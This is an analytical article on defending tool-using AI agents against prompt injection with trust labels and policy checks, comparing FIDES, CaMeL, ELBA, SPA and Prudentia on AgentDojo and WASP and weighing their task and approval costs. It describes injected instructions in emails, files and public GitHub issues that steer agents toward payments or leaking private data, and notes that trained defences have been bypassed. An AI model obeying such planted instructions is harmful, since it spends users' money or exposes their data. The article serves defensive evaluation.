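AgentDojo, a benchmark released by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues in 2024, simulates an assistant using tools in four settings: office software, the chat service Slack, travel booking and a bank account. For each of its 97 user tasks, a program checks whether the agent did what the user asked. To test security, the benchmark plants an attacker's instructions in data that the agent reads, and a second program checks whether the attack succeeded. Each user task runs with each attacker's goal in the same setting, so the Slack suite's 21 user tasks and 5 attacker's goals make 105 pairs.

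AgentDojo doesn't specify which data to trust, so anyone testing a taint tracker on it has to choose the labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks uses it. If one attack uses an email body, every email body gets the label U, whoever sent it. Under this rule, all three of the user's emails would be untrusted, and the assistant couldn't move the meeting even if the supplier had never written. A company whose mail server authenticates senders could label the colleague's email T and lose fewer tasks. The rule can also be too lenient, because it gives the label T to any field that no attack uses, such as the amount of a stranger's payment.

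Policies affect an agent's AgentDojo score as much as labels do, so comparing scores from two papers can be misleading. Costa and colleagues, for example, require a trusted decision for most consequential actions, but they let some tools run on an untrusted decision if everyone who receives the data is already allowed to read it. Many of the travel tasks use tools of this kind.

### What the checks cost in 2025

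Costa and colleagues mainly tested GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken. By their own count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without policy checks and none with them. AgentDojo's scoring program counted 160 without the checks and 20 with them. It counted as successes some attacks that the policy blocked, and others that did only what the policy allows, such as sending a Slack message that leaked nothing. The count of zero means that no attack violated the policy, but an attacker could still change the wording of a summary.

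The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking. The last column gives the share of tasks that Costa and colleagues classed as data independent, meaning that the same actions work whatever the untrusted data contains.

| Suite | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks | Data-independent tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% | 95% |
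| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% | 90% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% | 56% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% | 57% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% | 75% |

The checks cut the ordinary agent's average in half, and hiding untrusted data in variables, as FIDES does, recovered only 8 points. Results varied widely between suites. In the travel suite, the checks did not lower the ordinary agent's score, and FIDES did much worse than the ordinary agent, which it was supposed to improve on, because GPT-4o often used the variables wrongly.

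Attacks narrow the gap somewhat. When the data contained planted instructions, the agent without checks completed an average of 72% of the user's tasks, down from 84%, while FIDES stayed at 50%.

### Forbidden tasks and mishandled ones

An agent can fail a task because the policy forbids it or because the model uses the taint-tracking mechanism badly. Costa and colleagues found both among GPT-4o's failures. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Reading the file taints the context, and the policy then blocks the payment, as intended. In one Slack task, the user had named the channel, but the planner requested a list of all channels and tainted its context unnecessarily. In other tasks, it confused its variable names. A better model would avoid the last two mistakes, but the policy would still block the payments.

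The share of data-independent tasks is a rough upper limit on what FIDES can complete without breaking the policy. The limit is rough because an agent may still read an untrusted email and answer the user, and because planners sometimes guess correctly. In banking and Slack, FIDES with GPT-4o was within 10 points of this limit, so a better model could add little. In the office and travel suites, it was 36 and 49 points short. Most of that gap came from the model, though some was ordinary error, since even the unprotected agent failed a quarter of the office tasks.

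With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%. Its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

Turning off the policy checks isolates the second kind of loss, because any remaining shortfall against an ordinary agent comes from FIDES's extra machinery. That shortfall was 23.7 points with GPT-4o and 6.3 points with o1. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison by letting every blocked action go ahead as if the user had approved it. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 56.3% of tasks and an ordinary agent 72.2%. With GPT-5, FIDES completed 78.9% and the ordinary agent 72.3%. FIDES's lead may be partly chance, but with that model the variables no longer seemed to reduce the number of tasks completed.

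When a policy blocks an action, it may still allow the task to be completed with a different plan. When Girrens and Wang turned on the label checks in SPA, completion on AgentDojo fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checker rejected about 53% of all runs before any tool ran, typically because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. But the planner was GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, and SPA allows only one planning attempt, so some of the rejected tasks may have had an acceptable plan that it didn't find.

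The checks in SPA also had few attacks to stop. Its planner never receives the results of tools, so only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded with the checks off. Turning the checks on stopped those four but lowered the completion rate by 24 points.

### CaMeL with newer models

Zhou and colleagues ran CaMeL and their own system, ELBA, on the Slack suite with four much newer models. ELBA's subagents can read untrusted data and still use some tools. The table shows how many of the 21 tasks each system completed when there were no attacks.

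| Model | CaMeL, no policies | CaMeL, with policies | ELBA, no policies | ELBA, with policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

With policies on, CaMeL completed about a quarter of the tasks and ELBA a little under half, but ELBA took about three times as long to run. ELBA makes further model calls as data arrives, while CaMeL writes a single program in advance.

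ELBA's best result, 10 of 21 tasks, matches the 48% that FIDES reached on this suite with GPT-4o. The two systems enforce different policies, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, both results are roughly what one would expect if the policy limits how many of these tasks an agent can complete, since only 12 of the 21 are data independent.

The models themselves have improved enough that all of AgentDojo's standard attacks failed in the same tests, against both systems and with all four models, even with the policies off. These attacks therefore can't measure what the policies add to a current model, but Zhou and colleagues' simulated takeovers of subagents can. The policies stopped every takeover, whereas 16% to 42% achieved the attacker's goal without them, depending on the model. The policies also lowered task completion in the same runs by 23 to 33 points.

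### Counting approvals as well as completed tasks

Kolluri and colleagues object to how earlier papers compared protected and unprotected agents. Many products don't let an agent take consequential actions without the user's approval. GitHub Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor, for example, reads without asking but needs approval for other tool calls. An ordinary agent therefore completes 84% of tasks if the user approves everything, while FIDES completes 50% with nobody to ask.

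They propose counting approvals. Let n be the number of tasks. The task completion rate with at most k approvals is

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals each) / n.

TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes without human approval, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate. The human-in-the-loop load is the total number of approvals across all completed tasks.

They also built Prudentia, an agent designed to need fewer approvals. It uses FIDES's labels and variables but also shows the planner the labels and policies. Before opening a variable that contains untrusted text, the planner has to explain why it needs the text and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards. If these include consequential actions, it can ask the user to endorse the text, and the endorsement keeps the context trusted. If the planner only needs to tell the user something, it can open the variable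 without asking.

With GPT-5, the four agents in the comparison did as follows on AgentDojo:

| Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent, asks only if the labels break the policy | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
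| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

The ordinary agent needed about three approvals for every four tasks it completed, while Prudentia needed about one for every eleven. Adding labels to the ordinary agent, without any hiding, removed about a fifth of the approvals and left the completion rate unchanged. FIDES and Prudentia enforced the same policies, so those policies allowed many of the tasks that FIDES couldn't finish alone, but completing them required a planner that took the policies into account.

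The planner also has to be capable enough to use the information it has. With GPT-4o, Prudentia finished 42.5% of the tasks alone, compared with 50.3% for FIDES.

The load counts only completed tasks, so an agent can lower it by failing tasks. FIDES needed 7.8 approvals with GPT-4o, but it also completed far fewer tasks than the ordinary agent. The count also treats all approvals as equal. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, a harmless email contains a to-do list of ten jobs. The user can endorse the whole email once or approve each of the ten jobs separately. If an attacker had added an eleventh job, the single endorsement would have covered that too. The measurements assume that there is no attack and that the user always says yes, so they measure how often the user is interrupted but not how well she decides.

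Prudentia's extra steps also cost money. With GPT-4o, a task cost about 4 to 6 cents, four to ten times as much as it did with the ordinary agent with labels. Kolluri and colleagues hadn't yet tried to reduce the cost.

Prudentia was also tested on WASP, a benchmark that plants attacks on copies of GitLab and Reddit and tests agents that browse them. It treated everything visitors had written as untrusted and the sites' own buttons as trusted. Depending on the model, attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 29% of the GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of the Reddit cases, and that agent needed an average of one to four approvals per case. No attack succeeded against Prudentia, and it needed no approvals. It also completed more tasks than the ordinary agent in seven of eight comparisons and the same number in the eighth, because planted text no longer interfered with the planner.

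This is the best result any of these systems has achieved, but it is easy to achieve on WASP because the benchmark has only two user tasks, posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither depends on what anybody wrote on the page.

### How Microsoft and GitHub set the trade-off

Microsoft and GitHub have built label checks into products, but only as experimental options. In GitHub Copilot CLI, the user must turn on the checks with the `FIDES_IFC` flag, and they cover only some of the tools. GitHub also provides a server that connects agents to its site through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for tools. The server labels its results if the user turns on the `ifc_labels` setting.

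GitHub's labels are coarse because they depend on the repository, where a project keeps its code and discussions. Files and issues from a public repository are labeled public and untrusted, and those from a private repository are labeled private and trusted. Microsoft describes an attack that these labels prevent, in which a stranger posts an issue in a company's public repository asking for information from a private one. Once an agent has read from both repositories, its context is untrusted and private, so the policy stops it from posting publicly. An agent that reads only public repositories, or only private ones, can work without interruption.

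Labels like these take almost no effort to assign, because GitHub already records which repositories are private. They are also wrong in some obvious cases. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into a private repository, the complaint is labeled trusted, along with any instruction hidden in it. An agent with an untrusted, public context is also still allowed to post publicly, so a stranger might get it to post something foolish in its owner's name, even though it has no secrets to leak.

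With finer labels, the system can ask the user for approval less often and give her more useful information when it does. In Microsoft's example policy for its chat service Teams, an agent may send a message if the decision to send it was trusted, or if every member of the channel may already read the content. Otherwise the system asks the user and tells her who would gain access. But someone has to write or choose a policy for each tool, and also write a function that passes labels from the tool's arguments to its results. For tools that nobody has labeled yet, Microsoft suggests relying on the short descriptions that some tools already have. For example, a tool that only reads from a closed system could always run, and a destructive one could always require approval.

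In Microsoft's Agent Framework, the developer sets the trade-off for each tool. Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports from the public. It may read the reports and comment on them, but it can't write to a file while anything untrusted is in its context, and it can't post a comment while anything private is. If someone uses a report to trick the agent into opening a file of passwords, the agent can read the file, but the framework blocks the comment that would publish it.

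The developer also decides whether a violation blocks the action or prompts the user for approval. Asking recovers some of the lost tasks, but it relies on the user to judge an action that the labels have already flagged. Microsoft admits that its approval requests are still coarse and has asked developers how it should explain them.

### What training and filters offer instead

Developers can instead train a model to ignore planted instructions, or add a filter that looks for them. Neither method forbids a whole class of tasks in advance, so the agent can still pay the bill in a file or act on what a website says. Costa and colleagues tested a simple version called Tool Filter, in which the model first chooses the tools the task needs and gives up the rest. Successful attacks fell from 152 to 20, about the same as the 21 that got past FIDES with its policy checks off.

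Models have improved a great deal since then. An agent that fails half its tasks because of a policy may look like a worse choice than one that completes nearly everything and resists all but 2% of attackers, as Claude Opus 5 did in the results from Schneier on Security.

But such a rate covers only the attacks in the test, and real attackers can change theirs. Kolluri and colleagues cite work by Milad Nasr and colleagues, who got past one combination of trained defences every time and past 12 others with similar ease. Zhou and colleagues note that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got around the defences of GPT-5.5. Adding more defences of the same kind may not help much. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies on the security of AI coding tools and found that most of the proposed defences rely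 on a model's judgement, so wording that gets past one model may well get past another.

Label checks don't have this weakness, though they depend on correct labels and policies. They also don't prevent a model from deleting the wrong file because it misunderstood its user. Kolluri and colleagues therefore claim only that labels can replace approvals meant for security, not those meant to catch mistakes.

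### When the guarantee is worth its price

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that label checks cost the user a share g of her tasks, each worth v to her. Without the checks, a share a of her tasks meets an attack, a share s of those attacks succeeds, and each success costs her L. If the checks stop every attack, they are worth having when

a · s · L > g · v.

Suppose g = 0.3, about the loss the policies caused in Zhou and colleagues' simulated takeovers, s = 0.02, and one task in a thousand is attacked, which is a guess. The checks are then worthwhile only if a successful attack loses more than 0.3 / (0.001 × 0.02) = 15,000 times the value of a task. If a task is worth £1, that threshold is £15,000, so the checks are worthwhile for an agent that can transfer £20,000 but not for one that books restaurants.

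The agent loses much less useful work if somebody can approve the blocked actions. If an approval reduces a task's value to the user by a twentieth, the threshold drops from 15,000 to 750. Attackers choose their targets, so a and s will probably be higher for an agent that controls more money.

Microsoft similarly recommends that developers use ordinary tool calls without labels for prototypes, for agents that can't do anything worse than give a wrong answer, and for agents that only move data from one trusted source to one trusted destination. It recommends labels for agents that read outside material and can also send messages, publish or spend money.

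Among agents of the second kind, the amount of useful work lost depends mostly on the task. An agent that forwards, files and summarises loses little if its model is good enough to handle variables. One that mainly carries out instructions from other people's documents will need approvals for much of what it does, and nobody may be there to give them. Jha and colleagues describe a level of autonomy at which a coding agent plans, writes and tests by itself, and a person reviews only the finished result. At that level, the relevant figure is the share of tasks completed without approvals. Either a blocked action waits until somebody reviews it, or the developer accepts the risk of relying on the model's training.

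The two approaches also work together as long as the filter only removes suspicious text and never relabels anything as trusted, because then its mistakes don't change the labels.
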